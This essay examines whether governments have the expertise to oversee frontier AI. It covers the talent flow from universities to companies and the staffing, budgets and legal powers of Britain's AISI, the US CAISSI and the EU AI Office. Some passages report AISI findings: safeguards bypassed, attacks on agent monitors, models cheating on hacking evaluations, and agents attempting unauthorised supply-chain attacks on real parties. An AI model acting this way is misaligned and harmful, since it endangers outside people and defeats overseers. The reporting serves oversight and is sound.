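The lag is an imperfect measure of know-how, and may understate or overstate the real gap. AISI counted from public releases, which leaves out any months of internal use, so the leading companies' lead could be longer. A developer can also catch up in ability without learning how a rival did it, by training its model on the rival's answers, a practice called distillation. Following is easier than leading, because followers already know that it can be done. The inventors of the laser went ahead despite assurances that it could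 not work. But US export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, so some of the lag is presumably due to a shortage of compute, and the gap in skill may be smaller than four months.

DeepSeek also appears to have skills of its own. At advertised prices, one attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. This seventyfold difference is probably partly due to good engineering, though a weaker model or a subsidy can also explain a low price.

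There is strong evidence that a developer outside the leading companies can match their models' abilities within a year. This weakens the idea that a few companies have know-how that nobody else can learn. But it is of limited help to officials, who mostly want to know about the newest models. For several months, only the company that built such a model has experience training anything like it.

Governments also have some of this experience. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a talk from Argonne, a US national laboratory, covers what works, what breaks and what it costs. It allots about half an hour to starting a run and an hour to keeping it running.

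### When engineers change employer

Know-how also moves when the people who have it change jobs. California, where many of the leading companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Companies there rely instead on trade-secret law, which protects specific confidential information.

In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI itself in a federal court in California, alleging that OpenAI was hiring its staff to obtain its secrets, including source code and methods for building data centres quickly. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 the judge dismissed an early version of the complaint because it described misconduct by departing employees but none by OpenAI. The judge allowed xAI to amend it.

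Courts can deal with copied files fairly easily, because copying leaves a record. They would find it much harder to stop an engineer from remembering that a certain kind of jump in the loss is harmless, and few people would want them to try. The most useful tacit knowledge is therefore also the hardest for a company to keep. A government can acquire it as a rival company can, by hiring someone who has it.

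### Judging a model without building one

In their 2002 paper *Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. This distinction gives a reason to doubt that only people who have trained a frontier model can judge one. If only they could, regulators would always have to defer to the companies.

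Collins acquired the second kind among physicists who look for gravitational waves. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, which was building detectors four kilometres long. Barish held that a 40-metre prototype had already shown that the noise could be kept low enough, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the large detectors would run in the same configuration as the prototype. They would not, and Barish agreed that the change could bring new noise, but only noise that hard work would remove.

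An AI regulator needs to be able to ask questions like that. Suppose a developer says that a safety method that worked on a small model will also work on the next large one. An official who knew about the mathematics problems in the Llama 3 tests would ask for cases where the method had been tried at several sizes. One who knew about BLOOM would ask whether the small model had more than 6.7 billion parameters. An official can ask both questions and understand the answers without having trained a model.

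Collins and Evans go further and argue that someone who has learned a field purely through conversation can make technical judgements as well as a practitioner can. They call the strongest form of this claim a bold conjecture. Their evidence includes a test in which Collins, after nearly ten years among gravitational-wave physicists, passed as one by answering written, non-mathematical questions.

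Few officials will have ten years. Collins and Evans say classroom study and wide reading are not enough, and they suspect the understanding fades without regular contact with practitioners. As one check, they ask whether a person knows, without being told, which papers the specialists take seriously. *On interactional expertise* objects that the category puts journalists, activists and some science administrators on the same level. This is a fair worry about a regulator, since an official could learn to talk fluently about training runs and still miss what was wrong with one.

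A third idea from Collins and Evans's 2002 paper is referred expertise. The managers of large scientific projects can't do all the work they oversee, but they have usually done hands-on research in a related field, and so know what such work involves. Someone who has trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a public supercomputer has this kind of expertise about frontier models. They have seen the loss jump and had to decide what to do, even if they have never managed 16,000 chips.

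So a regulator can judge a frontier model without being able to build one, but it needs people with the practical skill to test models well, and some who have trained smaller ones. They also have to keep talking to the engineers who train the largest models. Most of those engineers work for companies the regulator oversees, so these conversations keep its staff competent but also risk cultural capture. Engineers on open projects are a partial alternative, though they have not trained the largest models.

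Being able to judge the work doesn't settle who should decide. Collins and Evans would leave a purely scientific question to the scientists working on it, because they have to act on their conclusions and live with the chance of being wrong. They make an exception when the public is in danger. In their example, if gravitational waves turned out to cause cancer, the physicists' findings would stay the same, but an informed outsider could rightly press them to be more open about their remaining doubts. Similarly, a developer may be sure enough of a small-scale result to risk its own money on a training run, but a regulator who understands the result can ask whether the developer is also sure enough to put the public at risk.

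## The move of AI researchers from universities to companies

A government that wants to question a developer's engineers needs advisers who understand the work and don't depend on the developer for income. Many of the people who might qualify work at universities, but *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the share of AI researchers in the United States who worked at universities fell from 52 per cent in 2001 to 32 per cent in 2019.

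### From one auction to the offers of 2026

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a large margin. They then formed a company and auctioned it. The company had no product, so bidders were in effect competing to hire the three researchers. Microsoft, Google, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind, then a small London start-up, all bid, and Google won with $44 million.

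In early 2015 Uber announced a research partnership with Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and within months it had hired about 40 people from the university's National Robotics Engineering Center, including the director. The centre did contract work for the US military and other clients, so the government lost some of the people it had been paying for advice and machines.

The sums have since grown much larger. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. That researcher had co-founded a start-up and was already outside academia, but companies were also making large offers to students. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) describes a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, with no professional experience, who dropped out for a "high six-figure"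 offer from ByteDance, which created TikTok.

By 2026 the companies were also hiring outside computer science. In July the Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won the most prestigious award in mathematics and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Google and Anthropic had hired three economics professors since May. A rough count by The Atlantic, cited in 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), found more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. That is a small number compared with the thousands who teach in these fields, so the damage to universities depends largely on who the 80 are.

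### Counting where new PhDs go

The best-known figures come from a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020.

The figures come from the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association sends to university departments every year. Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada* counts people who specialised in AI, graduated that year from a department that responded, and took a job in government, academia or industry. It leaves out anyone who was unemployed or whose department had lost track of them. Response rates have ranged from 61 to 83 per cent. That variation could move a single year's figure by several points but could hardly produce a threefold rise.

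Stanford's AI Index reports a similar shift. Industry hired 40.9 per cent of new AI PhDs in 2011 and 70.7 per cent in 2022, while academia's share fell from 41.6 to 20 per cent.

Newer figures exist for computing as a whole, which includes many people who don't work on AI. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers people who graduated in 2024–25. US departments reported 2,093 new PhDs and knew what 1,515 of them were doing. Of those, 61.7 per cent had gone to industry and 32.2 per cent to academia. Industry's share of all 2,093 could be anywhere from 45 to 72 per cent, depending on how many of the other 578 went there.

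Industry's share was about the same in 2025 as in 2020. Among the 63 departments that answered the Computing Research Association's survey every year, it was 60.4 per cent in 2020, 54.8 per cent in 2024 and 61.4 per cent in 2025. Most of AI's shift to industry seems to have happened before the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in 2022.

Only 44 of the 1,515 went into government. Pay is presumably part of the reason. Citizenship rules probably are too, because most US federal jobs are open only to citizens and about half of the year's computer science doctorates went to students from abroad.

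### The careers of 42,000 researchers

Surveys of new graduates miss people who leave universities later. To follow them, Akcigit and colleagues matched published researchers to the US Census Bureau's employment records, which gave the jobs and earnings of 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The study counted someone as an AI researcher if they had published more in AI or a closely related subject than in any other field. It defined "industry" as every employer outside higher education, including hospitals and non-profits as well as companies such as Google.

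The gap between industry and university pay widened among the best-paid researchers. The threshold for the top 1 per cent in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, while the university equivalent rose from $301,000 to $392,000. These figures exclude unexercised share options, so the real gap was probably wider. The gap in average salaries was much smaller. In 2011–2021, men earned an average of about $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, and women earned about $113,000 and $77,000.

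The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2 per cent at the start of the 2010s to 3.4 per cent in the early 2020s. At the higher rate, a department that hired nobody would lose almost 30 per cent of its researchers in ten years. Among researchers under 40, the rate reached 6.6 per cent, and the department would lose half of them over the same period. However, some of these departures are ordinary graduations, because the data include doctoral students who have published a paper. About 70 per cent of those who left were still in industry five years later.

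Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left for industry with researchers who moved between universities, holding field, age and year constant and covering three years on either side of the move. Both groups had shown that they were willing to change jobs, which makes this a better comparison than one with people who stayed put. By the third year after the move, those who had gone to industry were publishing about 65 per cent fewer papers than the comparison would predict (the estimated coefficient is −1.04 on a logarithmic scale, and e^−1.04 is 0.35). They were also earning 63 per cent more and winning about six times as many patents, though from a low base.

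The data stop in 2021, before the largest pay offers, and they can't show what a paper that nobody published would have contained.

### Pay, computing power, models and colleagues

Knowing why researchers leave universities would help governments, because they can address some of the reasons. No government will match Meta's pay offers, but a government could pay for a computing cluster or pass a law giving academics access to companies' models.

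Money clearly moves some people. AI researchers who left universities gained 63 per cent in pay over those who changed universities, compared with 23 per cent for scientists in general. Meta's recruiting in 2025 came close to a natural experiment, because it targeted staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Low (2026), OpenAI countered with bonuses, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees that they were there for the mission and that he would not change the pay system. Amodei says Anthropic lost two people to Meta and OpenAI lost "several dozen". He was speaking at an investment bank's event and had good reason to make his staff sound loyal, and they may also have expected their shares to become very valuable. Still, if he is even roughly right, attachment to a project can outweigh a great deal of money. All of these people had already chosen industry, so the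 episode is weaker evidence about professors.

Professors who leave tend to cite computing power as the reason. Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, said on joining Google DeepMind that frontier safety research needed the company's data, compute and budget. Her colleague Joey Gonzalez told The Information that it would be very hard to give up industry's resources and go back to working with graduate students who have very little equipment (reported in 张, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*). Most tenured professors had already turned down better pay at least once, which suggests that something other than pay had changed, although the sums were smaller then and people may prefer not to admit to wanting the money.

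Some statistical evidence suggests that access to computing power contributed to the move. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which improves reliably with more data and computing power. Afterwards the rate at which young academics left for large, long-established firms rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent a year, while the rate for other firms stayed at 2.6 per cent. The large, long-established firms had the most computing power, but they also had the most money, which could also explain the rise. Akcigit and colleagues also defined a long-established firm as one at least 20 years old. Google, founded in 1998, reached that age in 2018, so part of the rise may reflect its change of category.

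Access to unreleased models is a newer attraction. Frazier and the economist Bharat Chandar note in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026) that company staff use models months before the public does, and that AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. Recent hires from economics and mathematics suggest that this access matters, since few people in those fields ever wanted to train a large model. Economists at Anthropic can also use data that no university has, on how millions of people use AI.

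The influence of colleagues is the hardest of the four to isolate, because the best colleagues go where the pay, chips and models are. Hinton went to Google with his students, and Uber hired a team that already worked together, so in both cases people kept their closest collaborators by leaving. Each departure also gives those who remain less reason to stay.

The evidence therefore supports both pay and research resources as causes of the move, but it doesn't reliably show how much each contributes. Comparing departures from universities that gained a large computing cluster with departures from similar universities that didn't would be much more informative than interviewing researchers who have already left.

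### Fewer people who are free to disagree

By 2019, 68 per cent of AI researchers worked outside universities, but only 32 per cent of papers came from industry. Officials who rely on published research see work from only a minority of the field. Conferences and journals draw their reviewers mostly from people who publish, so the move to companies reduces the number of reviewers as well as the number of papers.

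Some researchers who leave universities keep writing, but their employers have a say in what they publish. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that he had received policy papers from former academics whose new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. Carson didn't name the companies, so nobody can check his account, and he chairs a political fund that Anthropic backs. But companies commonly impose such restrictions, and Carson said he didn't blame them for it.

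The three economists show how hard it can be to tell an independent expert from one who works for a company. All three are on leave from their universities and had published on the economic benefits of advanced AI before they were hired. They will now produce research for decision-makers in government and business. One of them, Chad Jones of Stanford, joined Anthropic and was then named to a Federal Reserve task force on AI. Anthropic says he serves there as an independent expert. His advice may well be the same as he would have given from Stanford, but the Federal Reserve cannot check this.

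Their new employers may not have the evidence that officials want. Policymakers at a summit in India asked Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI until May 2026, what they could learn about job losses from ChatGPT data. She explained that a worker's conversations with a chatbot won't show that the employer is redesigning the whole process to do without the worker.

Researchers who stay in universities also have ties to companies. For years OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta let established professors keep a part-time university post and continue teaching. Anasse Bari of New York University told Sternlicht that dual appointments have declined because companies now pay for full-time commitment, though other professors saw no change. In earlier data, the share of academic AI researchers with a second job rose from 9.9 per cent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 per cent in 2017–2021, while it stayed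 flat among scientists overall. These records leave out most consulting income, so the true figures are higher.

Meta has extended the arrangement to students. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes a report that students in London, Paris and Tel Aviv could work in Meta's research laboratory while doing a doctorate at a local university. At least two of the people who wrote Meta's first paper on its Llama models studied this way.

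Companies also pay for research at universities. Google, for example, works with the University of Chicago on trustworthy AI. Many policy scholars welcome this funding because the researchers who receive it produce more papers and patents, while philosophers of science tend to think it corrupts the choice of research questions. The funding can have both effects, but the choice of questions matters more to a regulator than the number of papers.

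The prospect of a job may have a similar effect, even if the company pays the researcher nothing. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who has publicly vowed never to work for a large technology company, said that most people on his old floor at MIT could imagine a future at Anthropic. Someone in that position knows which findings would be awkward for the company without being told. Even Casper would accept money that came from an AI company through a third party, because it is so hard to do AI research without any.

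Departures affect students too. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), studied AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. Students from the universities they left later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was clear for departures of tenured professors, professors at top universities and specialists in deep learning. Gofman and Jin considered whether shocks to the city or university might explain the pattern and thought it unlikely. They favour the explanation that the students had learned less about AI. Founding a start-up is very different from advising government, but students who learned less about AI would presumably be worse at regulating it too.

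### What comes back, and what universities still do

Knowledge also flows out of companies. Meta built PyTorch and Google built TensorFlow, and both gave away the software, which academics use to train their own models. Eastwood, in *Study*, quotes Thompson himself as saying that industry's success at AI research isn't something to vilify. About 30 per cent of the researchers who moved to industry were no longer there after five years, which suggests that some return to universities, bringing skills they could not have learned from papers. Gonzalez describes this as the ideal cycle, but expects most of his colleagues now on leave to stay in industry. Others leave companies to work in government or to speak freely, as Hinton did when he resigned from Google in 2023 to talk about the dangers of AI. Governments have listened to him partly because he had worked at Google.

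Open projects in universities are fragile because they need researchers who stay long enough to finish them. Ruff (2026), in *From Campus to Community Part Two*, points out that Spark and Ray, two widely used systems for spreading computing work over many machines, came from Berkeley laboratories that planned five years ahead. In July 2026 Sanmi Koyejo left Stanford for Meta, shortly after one of his doctoral students developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model.

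Universities still train nearly everyone the companies hire, and they are training more of them. The 63 departments in the Computing Research Association's long-running sample awarded 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, about 50% more than in 2020. If a third of a much larger group stays in academia, the number of academics can grow even if their share of the field does not. Johns Hopkins is hiring more than 100 professors for a new institute of data science and AI, and has had hundreds of applications. Universities are therefore not emptying. According to Eastwood's summary of the *Science* article, the number of academic AI researchers has been roughly flat since 2006, while hiring in industry has risen eightfold.

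New university posts in AI don't necessarily replace the expertise that left. Harvard's science departments opened at least five AI-related faculty searches in 2026 despite a hiring freeze. *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026) reports that the departments want people who will apply AI to their own subjects, such as the life sciences. A biologist hired this way could give a minister excellent advice on whether a model is useful in a laboratory, but much less on whether its developer had trained it safely.

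## Government AI testing bodies and where their staff come from

As AI researchers moved from universities to companies, several governments set up their own bodies to test frontier models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), the United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the European Union has the European Commission's AI Office. AISI has a large budget and a strong record of testing, but no legal right to see a model. CAISSI also lacks that right and has a small fraction of AISI's budget. The AI Office has the right and pays contractors for some of the technical work.

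### AISI's people and software

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. According to AISI's log of its own work, it added 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024 and had a technical team of more than 30 by May 2024. It now says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion.

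In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the AI Security Institute (AISI) with drawing top technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector. Part of the attraction is probably the chance to work on unreleased models, which few universities can offer. AISI was still recruiting in October 2026, when it listed eight openings, though about half only invited expressions of interest.

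Until September 2026, the three people in AISI's senior scientific posts had all worked for frontier developers. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Chris Summerfield, the research director, came from the University of Oxford and had also worked at Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, but in governance and policy jobs, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). Leung's doctorate is also in AI governance. Leung gave up the post for personal reasons at the end of September and became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

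AISI's recent directors came from government, while people from industry and universities have directed its science. Adam Beaumont, the interim director until August 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes his successor, Henry de Zoete, as a long-term government adviser on AI who had also founded a start-up. AISI's new chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, had spent a decade in government departments.

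AISI's most widely used product is probably Inspect, a free software framework for testing language models, which it released in 2024. A test in Inspect consists of a set of problems, a solver and a scorer. The solver specifies how the model may attempt the problems, for example whether it can run programs and how many steps it may take. The scorer marks the answers, sometimes using another model. Because these parts are separate from the model being tested, a tester can run the same test on a different model by changing one setting. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. Outside scientists can use it to repeat AISI's published tests instead of trusting a summary, at least where AISI has also released the problems.

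### What AISI can test without help

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test an open-weight model on its own machines without asking anyone. It can also buy access to a closed model already on sale. It builds simulated company networks for its hacking tests, and in 2026 it ran seven models on two such networks, 122 times in all. It needs a developer's cooperation to see a model before release, to test one without its safeguards, or to study the company's internal systems. In July 2026, for instance, AISI described attacks on the monitors that frontier developers use to watch their own AI agents. An outsider could hardly have tried these attacks without being given access.

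AISI has published results that developers would probably have preferred not to see. In its first report on trends in frontier AI, summarised in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI said it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. In February 2026 it presented an automated method for defeating even the best-defended models. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. On 28 September it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks tamper with software that other people will later install.

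These results show that AISI produces its own evidence and is willing to publish it. They are weaker evidence that AISI contradicts developers, since a company may agree that its safeguards can fail. But a minister who has AISI's results no longer has to take the company's word for how easily its safeguards fail.

AISI has had accidents despite its skill. During the 122 runs, AI agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI disclosed this and in October published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. It has since tightened the security of its tests and says more work remains. A government that wants to test dangerous models also has to contain them, and developers have had similar accidents.

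British ministers turn to AISI for advice. In September 2026 it answered to a science ministry that the government was abolishing, and the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* moves it to the prime minister's office. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read to a committee of MPs from a letter AISI had just sent (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In it, AISI warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, that there is evidence this speeds up development, and that nobody knows how far it will go. The prime minister was relying on the state's own experts rather than on a company, but their advice on that question presumably still depends on what developers are willing to show them.

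### Seventeen days without new models

AISI cannot require a developer to hand over a model, a weakness that became obvious in September 2026. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* had reported that many people feared its work was insufficient, partly because it had no regulatory power.

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partner countries. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) adds that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. On 11 October,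 the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a sign of a softer American line on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri calculate that AISI got its access back after 17 days.

The episode is weak evidence about the companies' expertise, because a foreign government asked them to stop cooperating and they had no legal duty to continue. AISI kept its staff, its software and the models it could already reach, and its report on GPT-6 Astra came out four days after the news broke. But it lost the chance to examine the newest models early, when a warning is most useful.

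Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that legislation could give AISI a right of access. Such a law would be easiest to enforce for models sold in Britain, because Parliament could make testing a condition of sale. It would be much harder to enforce for an unreleased model on a server in California, particularly if the US government objected. Britain's difficulty is therefore partly geographic, and paying testers more would not solve that part.

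### CAISSI's shrinking independence

The United States set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and renamed it CAISSI in 2026. CAISSI is a research unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says that the center makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assesses foreign models. Its mandate also includes guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. CAISSI therefore tests an industry that it also represents abroad, and this could affect its judgement wherever its staff worked before.

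Like AISI, CAISSI can test open-weight models without the developers' permission. In 2026 it evaluated three from Chinese developers: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and, jointly with AISI, Kimi K3. Senator Budd's office cites the DeepSeek evaluation in its *CAISI Letter* (2026). To test closed American models, CAISSI depends on their developers' cooperation. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks companies to submit new models for review but does not require it (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026).

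The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department, to which NIST belongs, chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, but picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the paperwork. Mitchell (2026) quotes an official in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* who said only that the department wanted to go in a different direction. According to Mills, Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He resigned from the centre in July, and Mills reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director.

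CAISSI also stopped hiring. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, describes six teams and lists none of them as hiring. Their work includes hacking, chemical and biological risks, the security of AI agents, and general assessments of frontier models. CAISSI employs only US citizens, which would limit its choice of candidates even if it had vacancies.

In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI, the US centre for AI safety, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Members of Congress had begun asking about the missing reports in August. Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Similarly, Reuters reported a plan to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency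 officials to move to White House*, 2026). Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings in deference to the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

Both could happen, but the lack of published results matters more for expertise, because unpublished tests can inform only the officials who receive them. A senator who wants to question a developer's account of its model must again rely on the developer or on researchers outside government.

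### What CAISSI's budget would buy

The Associated Press gives CAISI's budget as $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts it at about $15 million for the 2026 financial year because it includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that the centre needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its work and up to $84 million for all its work under the administration's AI Action Plan. The president requested $27 million for 2027, close to the lower estimate.

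To reach these estimates, IFP sorted the centre's tasks into four groups, worked out how many people each would need, and checked the numbers against AISI and other testing organisations. It put the cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including overheads. Building tests and standards was the largest item, at $24.6 million, while running the tests and monitoring the field came to $13.7 million. IFP wants Congress to spend more, so its $84 million total is an advocate's figure, but it is close to what Britain already spends on AISI. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does.

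The researchers CAISSI is supposed to question have far more resources. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, usage over a working year of 250 days would come to $600,000.

1. One researcher uses 250 × $2,400, or $600,000 of AI a year.
2. CAISSI's $15 million would supply 25 such researchers, if it spent nothing on anything else. The $10 million in the Associated Press account would supply about 17.
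3. Researchers also need pay. Adding IFP's $350,000 brings the cost of each to $950,000, so $15 million covers 15 people.
4. On the same basis, the $84 million that IFP recommends would cover 88 people.

IFP did not budget for anything like this. It set computing at 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs, or about $5.7 million in the $84 million version. That would pay for as much AI as nine median OpenAI researchers use.

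The comparison overstates the gap in some ways. OpenAI does not pay list prices to use its own models, and a developer that wants its model tested will often let the testers use it for free. CAISI's staff may also need less AI than people building the next model. But testing is becoming more expensive. AISI found that letting an AI agent use more computing power changes how capable it appears and how fast the field seems to be advancing, so an underfunded tester may underrate a model.

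### The EU's powers and hired experts

The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, placed duties on developers of general-purpose models from August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce those duties took effect on 2 August 2026.

1. The Commission requires the developer to hand over documents and information, including the results of its own tests (Article 91).
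2. If that is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself. It can demand access through an API or by other technical means, and can ask for source code (Article 92).
3. It can tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
4. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules or refuses access. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

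These powers limit what a developer can choose to keep secret, but they have gaps. Article 92 mentions source code but not weights, so a developer might dispute a demand for weights. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market and exempts research and testing done before a model is released there. As a result, AISI may see a new model before the AI Office does, even though only the AI Office can compel developers to cooperate.

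To use its powers well, the AI Office needs staff who know what to ask for. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, but that figure includes lawyers, economists and officials who promote European AI. Its first director, Lucilla Sioli, is an economist and long-serving Commission official. The office is a directorate of the Commission, so it has no separate budget that can be compared directly with those of AISI and CAISSI.

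One of the Act's two ways to bring in expertise is a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who advise the office and can send it a formal alert when they suspect that a model poses a serious risk. An alert can prompt an evaluation, and the Commission may appoint panel members to carry it out. Members must be independent of any AI provider and declare their interests publicly. This rule is sensible, but it could exclude some of the people who know the most, because many academics who study AI have ties to companies.

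The office also pays contractors. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help over three years. The work covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation and wider social risks, along with software for testing AI agents. Spread evenly, that is €3 million a year, or around 4 per cent of AISI's annual funding. Contractors can start sooner than an office can recruit and train its own scientists. But specialist testing firms often also work for developers, and when a contract ends the office loses what the firm's staff learned on it. A drug regulator, by comparison, has permanent reviewers who can reanalyse a company's data.

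### Counting the leaders

The table shows how many of each body's leaders had worked for a frontier developer. For AISI, it covers the three scientific posts as they stood until September 2026. For CAISI, it covers the three people chosen to direct it in 2026, including the acting director. For the AI Office, it covers only the first director, whose post is administrative.

| | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
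|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical | Budget would pay for about 40 | More than 125, many not technical |
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10–15 million | Part of the Commission's |
| Can compel access | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Leaders from frontier developers | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

Four of the seven leaders came from developers, including all three scientific leaders at AISI, the body that has published the most technical work. The fourth was chosen to run CAISI but did not stay in the job.

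This count gives Leung, who worked on policy, the same weight as Irving, who led technical research, and it gives Burns as much weight as someone who served for years. The result also depends on the period. In 2024, Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended, was head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor. Most importantly, the count leaves out the people who write and run the tests. AISI says its technical staff come from companies, universities and non-profits, but does not give the proportions.

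It also omits people who move from government to AI developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. Such a move is not improper in itself, but the prospect of one may influence officials still in government.

### Do former insiders bring their employers' assumptions?

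The main argument against hiring from frontier developers is the risk of cultural capture, in which staff keep their old employer's habits of thought even if they feel no loyalty to it. Conflict-of-interest rules would not help, because they deal with shares and job offers.

Pre-deployment testers, for example, assume that a company will build the next model, and check whether the finished model is safe enough to release. An official from another background might have started by asking whether the company should train the model at all, or who would pay if it caused harm. A testing body has no mandate to settle these partly political questions. But when a government's main experts all work on testing, people can come to see testing as the whole of AI safety.

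The evidence for this argument is mostly circumstantial. Developers' own safety teams also study several of AISI's research areas, such as misuse in cyberattacks, safeguards, alignment and control. AISI describes part of its work as supporting companies' safety decisions, and it has research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. But it has also studied whether chatbots mislead voters, how criminals might use AI for fraud, and how well AI systems disclose what they are. These topics seem less likely choices for former employees of AI developers.

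CAISI and the AI Office offer a rough comparison with AISI. CAISI's recent directors came from the Energy Department and a university, and the AI Office's first head was a career official. Yet both bodies concentrate on much the same dangers as AISI, with biological weapons and cyberattacks near the top. This suggests that where leaders used to work has little effect on which dangers a body studies. The bodies may have recognised the same real threats, or the industry's assumptions may reach officials by other routes, such as shared research papers, joint tests and the EU's code of practice, which developers helped to shape. In the second case, a government could adopt the industry's view of the risks without hiring anyone from the industry.

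AISI relies on developers to grant it access voluntarily, so it would have to stay on good terms with them even if none of its staff had ties to the industry. If it were too gentle with the companies, an observer could not easily tell whether its staff's backgrounds or its lack of legal power was to blame.

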